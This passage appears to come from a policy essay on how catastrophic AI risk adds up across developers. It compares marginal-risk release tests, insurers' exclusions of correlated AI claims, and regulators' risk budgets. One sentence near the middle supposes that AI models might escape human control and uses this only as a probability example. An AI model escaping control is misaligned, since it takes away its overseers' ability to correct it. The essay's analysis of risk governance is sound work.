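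Courts have faced cases before in which no single party's contribution was necessary for the harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some courts would nevertheless hold all five liable. By symmetry, the Shapley rule would assign each company a fifth of the harm.

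If developers compare each release with the models already available, the contributions do add up to the total, because each is measured from the risk level after the previous release. But each contribution depends on the order of release. If the first developer in the example withdrew and re-entered last, its marginal risk would fall from 72 points to 2.88, even though its AI had not changed.

Even if individual contributions add up to the total risk, the total can still grow too large. Suppose each company accepts a release that adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and companies together make twenty such releases. Every release passes, and the total rises by 2 points. Alaga and Chen warn that each model can appear safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. A company can also pass the test by splitting one large step into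 several small ones, as *marginal risk is bs* points out. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, share more information about what drives risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable.

### When a marginal test is fair

The case for using marginal risk is the same as Merton and Perold's case for with-without contributions. Anyone deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what that release would change. If an equally capable model is already available to anyone, blocking a second one gives up its benefits and may hardly reduce the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

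Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability reliably, but a company can test whether its model helps people more than existing tools do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers judge increases in risk against a suitable base case.

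Lowering safeguards to match a competitor needs more justification than releasing a similar model. Williams and colleagues argue that lowering safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

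Other risks are even less likely to stay constant. Bad medical advice harms more people if more people use unsafe models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second model's marginal risk is almost its full stand-alone risk.

A company also has to know what its competitor's model can do and what safeguards it has. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed a capability threshold, and judging another company's model is harder. Even a correct judgment can start a race to the bottom, because the least careful developer sets a baseline that others may follow.

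European transport regulators avoid some of these problems by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. If a new train replaces an old one, this rule keeps total risk from rising. But a new AI model is often used alongside existing ones, so the same rule would not limit total risk.

A regulator could use marginal risk to judge single releases and a pre-AI baseline to track the combined risk of all the models. It would have to estimate that risk for the models together, since adding their stand-alone risks can count the same danger several times.

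### Insurers and correlated claims

Insurers have more experience than AI companies deciding which shared risks they can carry. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, WR Berkley's proposal would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI.

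Correlation was probably not the only reason for this. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims were likely to increase. Insurers also pointed to recent lawsuits, including one in which an electrical company sought at least $110 million from Google over false statements in an AI-generated summary.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that correlated losses had become a leading concern. The insurer Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that AI may make losses "more correlated and systemic". According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients.

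Chubb's exclusion makes sense for an insurer because it removes failures that hit many clients at once and keeps separate claims, which diversify. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, so expected claims are $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the 99% VaR is about $124 million. If all the clients use one AI model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. With the exclusion, this common failure could still happen, but the clients, the AI company or the public would bear the loss.

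Insurers had not settled on one approach to AI by late 2026. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

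AI developers have trouble buying enough cover too. According to EconoFact, OpenAI could not get as much as it might need for future lawsuits, and some AI companies have considered using investors' money instead. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

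*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help the United States build a strong market for AI insurance. Higher premiums could discourage some risky uses, but insurance mainly divides the cost of accidents after they happen and sets no limit on their total probability.

### Who could set the total?

No authority currently sets a limit on the total catastrophic risk from all AI developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for intolerable AI risk before the next summit, in France. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) cited a United Nations panel that still considered shared thresholds urgently needed.

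Even a single company often has no measure of its total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often do not explain how they combine them. It is also unclear how a developer should add together economic damage, deaths and violations of rights, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

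A regulator would need the power to stop a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a company might have to notify a regulator if its estimated risk crossed a threshold, and that the regulator could have a veto or the company could need its permission. Those thresholds would apply to one company's decision at a time, so to enforce a limit on total risk, the regulator would also have to track the risk it had already approved.

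Suppose the total risk budget is 1% a year, existing models use 0.9%, and a new developer applies for 0.2%. The regulator could refuse, which would favour whoever applied first, or it could make an existing developer reduce its risk. Unlike a bank's business lines, the developers would have separate shareholders, and some might be outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

The regulator could let developers trade their risk allowances, so that a company would earn money by shrinking. But a trade can change the total risk. If X has a 1% risk that arises only in years when Y's 2% risk does, the total is 2%. If Y buys X's allowance and uses it for unrelated activities, the total can rise to 3%, even though the trade leaves the sum of the allowances at 3%. The regulator would therefore have to apply its limit to the sum of the allowances, or recalculate the total before approving each trade.

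Models with openly published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are the hardest to bring into such a system. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take published weights back. Many applications that depend on one open model can also share its flaws, and a correction helps only those that adopt it. A developer therefore cannot shed the risk of an open model the way a bank can sell a position that has become too risky. If the total risk turned out to be too high, most of the reduction would have to come from developers that still controlled their models.
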